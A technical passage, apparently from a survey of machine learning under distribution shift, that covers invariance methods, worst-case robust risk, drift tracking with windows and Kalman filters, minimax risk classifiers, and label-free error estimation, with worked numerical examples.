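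Those conditions are demanding. Suppose a scanner leaves a mark on images that is strongly associated with disease in hospital 1 and weakly in hospital 2, while a ward code shows the opposite pattern. A suitable combination of the mark and the code can predict disease equally well in both hospitals, so it looks invariant, but it is useless in a third hospital where neither is related to disease. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, in a linear model, that IRM relies on such unstable features unless there are more training environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, some classifiers that use only unstable features have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. A designer may have data from ten hospitals, but an image can easily contain more than ten unstable features.

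More flexible models do not remove the problem. The same work shows that, in the nonlinear case, IRM fails unless the training environments approximately cover the possible ones, and there is little need for IRM with such data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems of the kind that motivated it, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and sampling noise makes them worse.

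### Shifts in directions never seen in training

All these methods learn from the differences between training environments. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study what guarantees are possible if the deployment distribution also differs in ways the training environments did not.

In their model, the inputs are the sum of an environment-dependent shift and noise with the same distribution everywhere. The label is $y = \beta \cdot x + \xi$, where $\xi$ may be correlated with the noise in the inputs. Comparing environments identifies $\beta$ only in the directions in which the inputs have shifted. In the schooling example, $E[xy]$ is $2 \cdot 1 + 0.3 = 2.3$. In a city where average schooling is one unit higher and nothing else differs, $E[xy]$ is $2 \cdot 2 + 0.3 = 4.3$. Subtracting the first value from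 the second cancels the unknown covariance of 0.3 and leaves 2, which is the squared shift times the true slope. Without a shift, the difference would be zero for any slope.

Many values of $\beta$ then fit the training data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk under new shifts, so the worst-case risk is only partially identified. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang therefore maximise the risk over both the allowed shifts and the parameters compatible with the training data, and call the result the *worst-case robust risk*. Its smallest value over all linear predictors is the best robustness that any method can guarantee within their model. The designer must assume a limit on the size of $\beta$ to keep the worst-case robust risk finite.

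Consider a single input, a test score with variance 1 and the same distribution in every training city. Suppose that least squares gives it a slope of 0.8 and leaves an error variance of 1, and that the designer knows only that the true effect lies between −2 and 2. If the average score in a new city can move by up to $s$, the worst-case robust risk of a slope $b$ is

$$s^2\,(2 + |b|)^2 + (0.8 - b)^2 + 1.$$

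The first term is the harm from the shift if the true effect is as far from $b$ as it can be. The other two are the expected squared error in training.

For $s^2 = 0.1$, the best slope is 0.55, with a risk of 1.71 compared with 1.78 for least squares. Once $s^2$ reaches 0.4, the best slope is zero, which means ignoring the test score. For $s^2 = 1$, ignoring it gives a risk of 5.64, compared with 8.84 for least squares. Anchor regression also gives a slope of 0.8, however large its $\gamma$, because the score did not vary with the anchor in training.

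Kostin, Gnecco and Yang prove the general version of this result. If deployment shifts stay within the directions seen in training, the best achievable risk levels off as the shifts become stronger. If some shifts go in new directions, that risk grows in proportion to their squared size, and for large shifts the best predictor does not use the inputs in those directions. The worst-case robust risk of least squares and anchor regression grows faster than necessary whenever unobserved causes distort the fitted slopes in the new directions. Anchor regression is close to optimal when the shifts in new directions are very small.

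This protection can make predictions much less accurate. If the true effect of the test score is 0.8, least squares keeps its expected squared error of 1 after the average score moves by one unit, while the predictor that ignores the score has an error of 2.28. The designer cannot tell from the training data which case applies.

They first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 inputs and seven environments. One environment was an unshifted reference, so the training data covered six directions of shift. When the test shifts stayed within those directions, the error of anchor regression remained almost constant as the shifts grew, while that of least squares rose steadily. When the test shifts included two new directions, the errors of all methods rose, but those of least squares and anchor regression rose much more steeply than that of the new estimator, which stayed close to the theoretical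 optimum. The test favoured this estimator, because the researchers chose the true parameters to be as harmful as possible and gave the estimator the size of the new shifts.

Their second test used measurements of gene activity in single cells, from experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from the activity of the three genes most closely related to it. The training data combined 10,691 untreated cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that suppressed one of the other two predictor genes.

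When there were no new kinds of suppression, anchor regression and the related method DRIG, which also uses changes in variance, had the lowest errors. When even a third of the cells came from new experiments, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new estimator did better than all of them. Its lead grew with the share of new experiments, and its error stayed fairly stable as the suppression became stronger, although the real data need not follow the linear model. This is encouraging evidence that the method is not too cautious to be useful in practice, but each task had only three inputs, so we can infer little about larger problems from it.

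*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) develops a similar idea for classifiers. It uses neural networks to search for the worst deployment distribution compatible with the training data and a set of causal assumptions. In one example, a classifier that used two inputs had an error rate of 90% under that distribution, while one that used only the stable input still performed well. The paper also uses the method to search for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, which was 5% in one example and 18% in another.

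### Tests in hospitals, with one environment and with a few labels

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applied anchor regression to patient data from several hospitals. The hospitals were the anchor, so the method penalised differences in average prediction error between them. The gains were largest in the hospitals that differed most from the training data, which is consistent with the theory.

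Yang and colleagues try to avoid the need for data from several environments. They assume that $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g(x)$. The average squared error of the true function $g$ is then the same at every predicted value. Their method creates artificial environments by reweighting the training cases according to predicted value, and penalises a predictor if its average error differs between them.

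In one simulation, $y$ is twice a first input plus noise, and $y$ causes a second input, as a disease causes a symptom. Ordinary training uses both inputs and has an expected squared error of 2.86, but this rises to between 8.9 and 13.9 under three different changes in how the second input depends on $y$. The new method almost ignores the second input, and its error is about 4.0 with or without these changes. In a harder version with a neural network, the error of ordinary training rises from 0.50 without a shift to between 2.4 and 5.0 with one. With a strong penalty, the new method's error is 1.5 without a shift and between 1.6 and 2.3 with one. The true function's error is about 1 throughout, so the network recovered the stable relation only in part.

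The method relies heavily on the assumption about the noise. In the schooling example, $u$ is correlated with $x$, so it is not independent of $2x$. If both are normally distributed, the squared error of the true slope varies with the prediction, while that of the least-squares slope does not. The method would then select the least-squares slope of 2.3 over the true slope of 2, and we could not detect this mistake from a single training distribution.

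A few labelled examples from deployment may be more useful than another assumption. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that ordinary training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. One reason is that the training data often do not determine which inputs are stable, and another is that the stable inputs alone may predict poorly.

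They illustrate this with a label that has two causes and two symptoms. In deployment, both causes and one symptom shift by $t$. A model that uses only the causes has an expected squared error of 1 whatever $t$ is. Adding the symptom that does not shift lowers the error to 1/2. A model with all four inputs has an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$, which is the lowest of the three until $t$ exceeds 1.22. If the training environments differ only in one of the causes, invariant causal prediction keeps just that cause, and IRM gives the same model as ordinary training. Both models' errors grow without limit as $t$ increases.

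The researchers therefore train one model on each plausible set of inputs and use labelled deployment data to choose among them. They prove that, for linear models with ample training data, the number of labels needed to tell a good model from a bad one is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their expected squared errors. With far fewer labels, no algorithm can reliably benefit from knowing the candidates. At $t = 3$, the model with all inputs has an error of 1.33 and the best stable model has an error of 0.5, so $\Delta$ is 0.83. At $t = 1.5$, $\Delta$ is only 0.083, and telling the two apart takes about ten times as many labels. Large shifts therefore take the fewest labels to detect, and knowing a stable relation also helps most when shifts are large.

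## Tracking a distribution that drifts over time

In many applications, labelled examples keep arriving after deployment. An airline finds out every day which flights were late, and users of a spam filter report messages that can be used to train it. The designer can update the assumed averages with these examples instead of fixing them in advance. But old examples come from a distribution that has since changed, and there may be too few recent ones for a precise estimate.

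### How much of the past to use

Suppose that an average moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, and that each step brings one observation with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of the latest $w$ observations has variance $\sigma^2/w$. These observations are about $w/2$ steps old on average, so under steady drift the estimate lags behind the current value by about $\Delta w/2$. The expected squared error is then about

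$$\frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \left(\frac{\Delta w}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = (2\sigma^2/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the best window holds about 27 observations.

| Window | Variance | Squared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.51 |

Once the window has its best length, a longer archive does not reduce the typical error, which stays at 0.24 whether the records go back a month or ten years. The error is proportional to the cube root of $\Delta$, so halving it would require drift to be eight times slower.

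*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a similar result from the 1990s for binary classifiers. Let $\nu$ be the VC dimension of the model family, a measure of its flexibility. For linear classifiers, $\nu$ is the number of inputs plus one. If consecutive distributions differ by at most $\Delta$ in total variation, the error due to noise and drift is at most proportional to $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$, and no method can guarantee a better rate. A linear classifier with a thousand times as many inputs therefore needs drift to be about a thousand times slower for the same guarantee. This is discouraging for large models, although neural networks often do much better than guarantees based on VC dimension suggest.

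### Sudden and gradual change in econometrics

Economists often assume that parameters stay constant for long periods and then change suddenly, for instance when a central bank adopts a new policy. If they know the date of a possible break, they can estimate the parameters before and after it and test whether they changed. If they don't know the date, they can compute the test statistic for every candidate date and take the largest value. But the largest of many statistics is often high by chance, so the usual 5% threshold is too low. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993 for a broad class of estimators that includes GMM. For one parameter and a break anywhere in the middle 70% of the sample, the threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7.

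The break test can detect changes that the J test misses, such as a schooling slope of 1.9 in the first half of the data and 2.1 in the second. With 1,000 observations, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.126, so the statistic at the true date is about 2.5 and the break test would probably miss the change too. With 4,000 observations, the statistic is about 10, and the test would detect the change more often than not.

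In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method chooses the break dates that minimise the total squared error when each segment has its own parameters, then tests whether another break would improve the fit by more than chance would. All these tests need data from both sides of a break, so the usual versions do not test for breaks in roughly the last 15% of the sample, the part that matters most to a deployed system.

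Even a researcher who knows when the break happened shouldn't always discard everything before it. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that some older data can improve a forecast, because the reduction in variance may outweigh the bias. Suppose an average jumps by $\delta$ and there have been $v$ observations since. Including $m$ earlier observations gives an expected squared error of

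$$\frac{\sigma^2}{v+m} + \left(\frac{\delta m}{v+m}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest at $m = v/(2v\delta^2/\sigma^2 - 1)$ when the denominator is positive. For $\sigma = 1$, a jump of 0.3 and 20 new observations, the best choice is to include about eight old ones, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.050 to 0.043. With only five new observations the denominator is negative, and it is best to use all the old data. After a jump of 1, old data are almost worthless. Since the size and date of a break are uncertain in practice, Pesaran and Timmermann also considered testing windows on recent data and averaging the forecasts from several windows.

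For gradual change, economists use models with *time-varying parameters*. The simplest version is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = \theta_t + v_t,$$

where the parameter $\theta_t$ takes a random step with variance $q$ and the observation noise $v_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The *Kalman filter*, an algorithm from engineering, estimates $\theta_t$ by moving the previous estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If the previous estimate had error variance $s$, the fraction it moves is

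$$K = \frac{s+q}{s+q+\sigma^2},$$

and the new error variance is $K\sigma^2$. In a regression, $\theta_t$ is a list of coefficients and the same steps use matrices.

With $\sigma = 1$ and random steps of typical size 0.01, $K$ settles at about 0.01 and the mean squared error at 0.0100. The best fixed window would hold about 173 observations and have a mean squared error of 0.0115. The filter does better because it reduces the weight of each observation gradually as it ages, instead of dropping it abruptly.

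The filter is this accurate only if the parameter follows a random walk. If the parameter rises by 0.01 at every step, the filter lags behind by about 1.0, ten times its calculated standard error. Estimating the parameter's rate of change as well removes the lag under steady drift but makes the estimates noisier.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The window formula requires $\Delta$, which designers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal developed an algorithm that does not need it. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each window size $r$, it finds the function in the model family whose averages over the latest $r$ and $2r$ examples differ most. If that difference is at most $4S(r)$, where $S(r)$ is a bound on sampling error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{r}$, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and uses the latest $r$ examples.

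Mazzetto and Upfal proved that, with high probability, the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best error bound available if the drift were known. The algorithm achieves this without estimating the drift, which would often be impossible with only one example from each distribution. If there is no drift, it uses at least half the data.

But the constant can be large. Take the average that rises by 0.01 per step, and optimistically let $S(r)$ be exactly $1/\sqrt{r}$. At $r = 64$ the two averages differ by about 0.32, below the threshold of 0.5, so the window doubles. At $r = 128$ they differ by 0.64, above the threshold of 0.35, so the algorithm stops. The typical error is 0.65, compared with 0.24 for the best window. The theorem solves an open problem by showing that adaptation is possible in principle, but a practical version would probably need lower thresholds. It would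 also need a fast way to find the function whose two averages differ most, which depends on the model family. Mazzetto and Upfal provide a fast method for linear regression and some classification problems.

*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) applies a similar stopping rule to labels from several unreliable sources. The rule determines how much past data to use when estimating how the sources' answers are related.

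If some features of a distribution drift faster than others, using one window for all of them makes some estimates less accurate than they could be. Suppose a second average moves by only 0.0001 per step. Its best window is about 585 observations, and a window of 27 would make its mean squared error about 14 times as large.

### Classifiers built from bands around averages

*Minimax risk classifiers*, which Santiago Mazuelas and colleagues introduced in 2020, make it possible to track each feature separately. The designer chooses functions $\Phi(x,y)$ of the input and label, estimates their averages $\hat\tau$ and allows an error of up to $\lambda$ in each. The ambiguity set is

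$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,p : |E_p[\Phi(x,y)] - \hat\tau| \le \lambda \text{ for every component}\,\}.$$

The classifier minimises the largest probability of error over this set. It may choose labels at random, so it specifies the probability of choosing each label.

Suppose we know only that label 1 has a frequency between 0.65 and 0.75. Always predicting label 1 then has an error rate of at most 35%. No other rule guarantees a lower rate, because if the frequency is 0.65, every other rule is wrong more often.

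Suppose we can also see whether a symptom is present, and we know the frequency of each combination of symptom and label to within 2 percentage points. Label 1 occurs with the symptom in an estimated 60% of cases and without it in 10%. Label 2 occurs with the symptom in 5% and without it in 25%. If we predict label 1 when the symptom is present and label 2 otherwise, the estimated error is 15%, and the error is at most $7\% + 12\% = 19\%$ for any distribution in the ambiguity set. Knowing these averages therefore lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the error from 35% to 19%, without assuming that one distribution is close to another.

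For larger problems, duality for moment sets turns the search over distributions into a convex problem with one weight $\mu_i$ for each average:

$$\min_\mu\; 1 - \hat\tau\cdot\mu + \varphi(\mu) + \lambda\cdot|\mu|, \qquad \varphi(\mu) = \max_{x,\,C}\, \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\Phi(x,y)\cdot\mu - 1}{|C|}.$$

Here $x$ ranges over the possible inputs and $C$ over all non-empty sets of labels. The minimum value is the worst-case error rate, so training also produces the guarantee. The rule gives each label a probability proportional to $\Phi(x,y)\cdot\mu - \varphi(\mu)$, or zero if that quantity is negative. If the quantity is zero or less for every label, the rule chooses among all labels with equal probability.

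In the example with only the label frequency, $\Phi$ is 1 for label 1 and 0 for label 2. The quantity to minimise is then $0.5 - 0.15\mu$ for $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and $0.35\mu$ for $\mu$ above 1. Its minimum is 0.35, at $\mu = 1$, where the rule always predicts label 1.

The term $\lambda\cdot|\mu|$ penalises reliance on poorly known averages. If the band in the example were ±0.20, the frequency could be as low as 0.50, and the guarantee would be no better than random guessing. With many features, the penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. If we use logarithmic loss instead of the error rate and fix the distribution of the inputs, the same construction gives logistic regression with this penalty, through the maximum-entropy link.

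Many users would rather always predict the most probable label than choose a label at random. When the most probable label is wrong, the random rule gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the fixed rule's error rate is at most twice the random rule's. With two labels, a guaranteed error rate of at most 35% for the random rule can thus become an uninformative upper bound of 70% for the fixed rule. Mazuelas and Álvarez note in later work that the fixed rule often does at least as well in practice.

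### Following each average at its own rate

In *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022) adapted these classifiers to drift. They point out that ambiguity sets defined by statistical distance could require complicated tracking when the distribution keeps changing, while averages are comparatively easy to track.

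The method splits each average into the frequency of a label and the average of an input feature among examples with that label. In the benchmark tests, it estimates the frequency from the latest 200 labels. A separate Kalman filter tracks each feature average, with its own estimates of noise and drift. In electricity markets, for instance, demand patterns often change differently from generation patterns, and separate filters can adapt to each. The filter can model the average as a random walk, or it can also track the average's speed and acceleration.

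When a new labelled example arrives, the method updates the averages and the bands around them, then solves the convex problem again, starting from the previous weights. It doesn't need to store the full history, and the computation per step does not grow with the length of the stream. In tests, each step took about 14 to 52 milliseconds, depending on how accurately the method solved the problem. Other methods took 2 to 12 milliseconds per step.

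If every true average lies within its band, the current distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, so the random rule's true error rate is at most the reported one. If some averages leave their bands, the guarantee needs a correction. In a form that the same researchers give in later work, the true error rate is at most

$$R(\mathcal{U}_t) + \sum_i \left(|\tau_{t,i} - \hat\tau_{t,i}| - \lambda_{t,i}\right)|\mu_{t,i}|,$$

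where $R(\mathcal{U}_t)$ is the reported worst-case error rate and $\tau_{t,i}$ are the true averages. Suppose the frequency of label 1 has fallen to 0.55 while the band is still 0.70 ± 0.05. The true frequency lies 0.10 outside the band and the weight is 1, so the limit rises from 35% to 45%. This is exactly the error rate of always predicting label 1.

The correction shows that the guarantee weakens gradually and that features with zero weight cannot affect it. But calculating the correction requires the true averages, so a user cannot tell from the formula when the reported error rate is too low.

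Álvarez and colleagues also bound the total number of mistakes. With 95% confidence, the observed error rate over $T$ steps exceeds the average guarantee, including any corrections, by at most $\sqrt{6/T}$. This margin is 7.7 percentage points for 1,000 steps and 0.3 for the 539,383 flights in their dataset on delays.

### How it does on benchmarks

Álvarez and colleagues compared their method with ten others on 12 standard datasets. The version that always predicts the most probable label had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, on nine datasets. Its average rank was 1.5, compared with 4.8 for the best competing method, dynamic weighted majority. The table shows the error rates on some of the datasets, including two where their method was not the best.

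| Dataset | Minimax classifier | Same with one common rate | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 33.9% | 40.1% | 36.3% |
| Flight delays | 39.4% | 44.5% | 37.8% |
| Usenet 2 | 29.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| Email spam | 33.9% | 48.4% | 34.6% |
| Shuttle | 10.6% | 70.4% | 16.9% |

The second column is the most direct test of whether separate rates help. There, every filter used the average of the separate gains, and the error rate was higher on all 12 datasets. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a common rate chosen to minimise the error could have done better than the average gain.

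One of the best-looking results, a 0.17% error rate on credit-card fraud, is uninformative. Only about 0.17% of the transactions in that dataset are fraudulent, so always predicting "no fraud" does equally well.

The researchers could check the guarantee at individual steps only on simulated data, where they knew the true distribution. There, the average reported limit stayed close to the average true error rate. On two real datasets, the limit on the total number of mistakes was also close to the observed number. These guarantees were therefore fairly tight, but even a tight guarantee is of limited use when the classifier is poor. On nine of the 12 datasets, the classifier's error rate was between 29% and 40%.

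### Learning from a sequence of related tasks

Labelled examples may also arrive in batches. In one dataset for predicting gender from portraits, each batch contains a few photographs from one period. *Minimax Forward and Backward Learning of Evolving Tasks with Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2023) treats each batch as a separate task and assumes that the changes from one task to the next are independent and average zero.

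Under this assumption, a Kalman filter combines the average from the new batch with the estimate from earlier batches. Álvarez and colleagues measure the benefit by the *effective sample size*, the number of examples from the current task alone that would give the same performance guarantee. Suppose that each batch has $n$ examples, that features have variance 1, and that the expected squared change between tasks is $d$. After many tasks, their formula guarantees an effective sample size of

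$$N = \frac{n}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{n^2}{4} + \frac{n}{d}}.$$

With ten examples per task and a typical change of 0.1 standard deviations between tasks, so that $d = 0.01$, the effective sample size is 37. It rises to 321 if the typical change is 0.01 standard deviations. If the typical change is a whole standard deviation, the effective sample size is 11, so earlier tasks add almost nothing to the ten current examples.

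The designer has to estimate $d$ too. The proposed estimate averages the squared differences between recent batch averages, but these include sampling noise as well as real changes. With ten examples per batch, noise adds about 0.2 to a true $d$ of 0.01. Using 0.21 in the formula gives an effective sample size of about 13.5 instead of 37. Overestimating $d$ is the safer error, but when batches are small it loses most of the gain in effective sample size.

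*Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2025) extends the method to several settings. Besides predicting the next batch, the method can use later batches to improve classifiers for earlier ones, which helps when old tasks still matter. Most of this benefit comes from the three tasks that immediately follow the one being improved.

They compared its predictions of the next batch with those of three other methods on six datasets. With 100 labels per task, it had the lowest error rate on all six, but with ten it had the lowest on three. On data from a power supply, for example, its error rate with 100 labels was 29.0%, and the best competitor's was 33.1%. With ten labels, its error rate was 40.3%, and the best competitor's was 34.3%.

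The gains were larger on image datasets when the method also learned from the current batch and could revise earlier classifiers. With ten labelled portraits per task, its error rate was 14.2%, compared with 38.6% for the best of three competitors. For most of the image datasets, its inputs were features from a pretrained neural network. The competing methods ran with default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

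One dataset violates the assumption about drift. It contains handwritten digits rotated by a random angle drawn independently for each task, so neighbouring tasks are no more alike than distant ones. With ten labels per task, the drift-tracking method had an error rate of 44.1%, compared with 19.3% for the best competitor. A method that tracks drift is misspecified when the distribution changes without trend or memory, and it can then do much worse than one that learns from all tasks together.

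The bands in these experiments were also narrower than a reader would expect from the word "guarantee". Their half-width was 0.7 standard errors, so each band contains the true average only about 52% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. With hundreds of features, some averages will almost certainly lie outside their bands. The reported error rate can still be close to a valid limit, because the correction formula offsets violations in some bands with slack in others. In simulations, the reported rate followed the true error rate closely. For a high-stakes decision, though, a designer would probably want wider bands and have to accept a higher guaranteed error.

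### More classes, more data and other losses

Exact training gets harder as the number of labels grows, because the convex problem has $2^k - 1$ constraints per training example for $k$ labels. That is 1,023 for ten labels and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, avoid listing every constraint. Their algorithm solves a smaller problem with a few constraints and features, adds the constraints that the solution violates most, and repeats. It can add features in the same way. To find the most violated constraint for an example, it sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time until the value stops increasing, so the computation per example grows only slightly faster than the number of labels.

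On 70,000 handwritten digits with ten labels, training took about 42 minutes instead of 50 hours. On 60,000 images with 100 labels, it took 27 hours, while earlier methods for these classifiers did not finish. On two-label data with many examples, the algorithm was about ten times as fast as earlier methods, but only about twice as fast when the data also had many features. This is progress, but 27 hours is still long for a linear classifier on 512 precomputed features. The tests trained each classifier only once, on a fixed dataset, whereas the version for drift must solve a new problem at every step. The running time of the drift version's 2025 algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of labels, though the sorting method might avoid this.

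Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, make the approach work with the stochastic gradient methods used to train neural networks. They replace the error rate with the loss

$$\beta\left(1 - h^{1/\beta}\right),$$

where $h$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. At $\beta = 1$ this is the random rule's probability of error, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches logarithmic loss. If a training label is wrong and the classifier gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 under logarithmic loss but only 1.35 at $\beta = 1.4$. A few wrong labels therefore have less influence. The loss is never below the probability of error, so a limit on its worst case is also a limit on the random rule's error rate.

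For a given feature representation, the minimax formulation is convex, unlike the earlier method of training with the same family of losses. When 40% of the training labels in a 100-class image dataset were corrupted, a network trained with the minimax formulation reached 52.7% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the earlier method and 42.3% for ordinary logarithmic loss. Without corrupted labels, all three were close to 64.5%. On the corrupted data, however, logarithmic loss gave considerably better calibrated probabilities.

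This gain in scale weakens the protection against shift. Bondugula and colleagues fix the distribution of the inputs and let only the relation between inputs and labels vary, so that they can write the objective as an average over training examples. Their bands also extended only 0.00001 standard deviations on each side, which gave good accuracy but is hundreds of times smaller than the sampling error. The new loss helped the networks, but their worst-case values were therefore not credible guarantees for deployment.

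Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, connect the width of the bands to the share of training labels that may be wrong. *Boosting* combines many simple rules, such as small decision trees. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions for which the average of each rule's prediction times the label is close to its average in the training data. With labels of −1 and 1, and predictions between those values, flipping one label changes this product by at most 2. If at most 1% of labels are wrong, label errors can shift each average by at most 0.02, even if an adversary chose which labels to flip. The designer can add this amount to the allowance for sampling error, which gives the limit on distribution shift an unusually clear justification.

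### When change is sudden or labels are late

Tracking works best when the distribution changes slowly compared with the rate at which labels arrive. Suppose the frequency of label 1 suddenly falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Always predicting label 1 now has an error rate of 50%, but the reported guarantee is still 35%. If the frequency estimate comes from the latest 200 labels and the band stays at ±0.05, the band will not contain the true frequency again until 150 new labels have arrived, and the reported error rate will be too low until then.

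A designer can shorten this delay by testing for a break and discarding most of the older data after finding one, but the test needs about 47 labels for a new frequency of 0.50 to differ from 0.70 by three standard errors. Filters that re-estimate the amount of drift also react, but only after the jump has appeared in the labels. The jump makes recent changes look larger, which widens the bands and gives new data more weight. For a guarantee to hold immediately after a break as well, the bands must already be wide enough to include it, which in this example would mean a guaranteed error of 50% all the time.

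Late labels cause a similar problem under gradual drift. The 2022 method assumes that each true label arrives before the next prediction, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. When a task has no labels yet, Álvarez and colleagues keep the previous estimate and add the expected squared change $d$ to its error variance. With ten examples per task and $d = 0.01$, an estimate made just after labels arrive is as precise as one from 37 current examples. After ten tasks without labels, the equivalent number falls to eight.

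How much the bands should widen depends on the kind of drift. Suppose the frequency of label 1 is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, the band is one standard error on each side, and labels arrive 12 months late. If the frequency takes independent monthly steps of typical size 0.01, the half-width grows to 0.061 and the guaranteed error rises from 35% to 36%. If the frequency may move by 0.01 in the same direction every month, the half-width must be 0.17 and the guaranteed error is 47%. We can't yet check which assumption is right because the labels for those months haven't arrived.

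## Estimating a model's error without labels

*Unsupervised risk estimation* is the task of estimating a fixed model's expected loss from unlabelled deployment data. It can succeed even where accurate prediction fails, and the estimate is still useful then. For example, a hospital that learns its diagnostic model is wrong in 40% of new cases can take the model offline. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016) presented the task as one of two alternatives to the usual aim of low expected error, the other being to let a model answer "don't know".

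Unlabelled data alone say nothing about $p(y|x)$, so every method needs an assumption. The oldest is that several predictors make their mistakes independently.

### Three classifiers and no answers

Suppose three classifiers label the same cases as +1 or −1. Let $r_i$ be the prediction of classifier $i$ and $y$ the unknown true label. The product $z_i = r_i\,y$ is 1 if the classifier is right and −1 if it is wrong, so its average is $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, where $a_i$ is the classifier's accuracy. We cannot observe $z_i$, but we can observe $r_i r_j$, which is 1 when classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree and −1 when they disagree. Because $y^2 = 1$, $r_i r_j$ equals $z_i z_j$.

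Now assume that the errors are independent given the true label, and that each classifier is equally likely to err on both labels. Then $E[r_i r_j] = c_i c_j$. If the classifiers agree pairwise on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases,

$$c_1c_2 = 2 \cdot 0.74 - 1 = 0.48, \qquad c_1c_3 = 0.32, \qquad c_2c_3 = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \cdot 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

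So $c_1 = 0.8$, which makes $c_2 = 0.6$ and $c_3 = 0.4$. The accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 also solve the equations and would mean accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Agreement rates cannot determine the sign, because reversing all three classifiers' answers leaves the rates unchanged. Assuming that one of these classifiers is better than chance is enough to determine it. For panels of language models, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the sign by majority vote, which assumes that the majority is usually right.

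The agreement rate between two classifiers is not enough to determine their accuracies, because a rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%. With three classifiers and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the estimate of the first classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, the same as with 145 labelled cases. It therefore takes about seven unlabelled cases to match one labelled case, but unlabelled cases often cost almost nothing.

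Philip Dawid and Allan Skene treated the more general problem in 1979, allowing error rates to differ between labels. With two labels, three classifiers have six error rates, and the frequency of the labels is a seventh unknown. The frequencies of the eight possible patterns of answers sum to one, so they give seven independent equations. These are just enough to find the unknowns (again up to a swap of the labels), but leave none for a test.

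### From error rates to other losses

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the idea to losses such as logarithmic loss. They replace the three classifiers with three *views*, which are parts of the input that are independent of each other given the true label. For a patient, the views might be an X-ray, a blood test and a questionnaire. The loss must also split into

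$$L = A(x) - f_1(x_1, y) - f_2(x_2, y) - f_3(x_3, y).$$

This holds, for example, if each view has its own neural network that scores every label, and the model adds the scores across views before converting them to probabilities. Then $f_v(x_v, y)$ is the score for label $y$ computed from view $v$, and $A(x)$ does not depend on the label.

Logarithmic loss is harder than counting errors because scores can take any value. Describing their whole distribution would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of labels. Independence specifies that distribution only in part, and Steinhardt and Liang use only the moment conditions that follow from it, in the tradition of Anderson and Rubin and of GMM. Let $\pi_j$ be the frequency of label $j$ in deployment and $(M_v)_{ij}$ the average score that view $v$ gives to label $i$ when the true label is $j$. For any two views,

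$$E[f_1(x_1,i)\,f_2(x_2,l)] = \sum_j \pi_j\,(M_1)_{ij}\,(M_2)_{lj},$$

and a similar equation holds for products of all three. Unlabelled data give the left-hand sides. An algorithm called tensor decomposition solves the equations for $\pi$ and $M$, and the expected loss is then

$$E[A(x)] - \sum_j \pi_j \sum_v (M_v)_{jj}.$$

The number of examples required grows in practice roughly as the cube of the number of labels, and it doesn't depend on the number of inputs or model parameters. It is also larger when a label is rare or when two labels receive similar average scores.

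The label frequencies, the appearance of each class and the relation $p(y|x)$ may all change under the shift, and the model may be misspecified. But the views must be independent given the label in deployment, and the model's labels must still match the true ones on average. The second requirement is needed because of the sign problem again. If the deployment site swaps the meanings of two labels, the data look the same. The method therefore reports the smallest loss over all ways of renaming the labels, which Steinhardt and Liang call the "optimistic risk".

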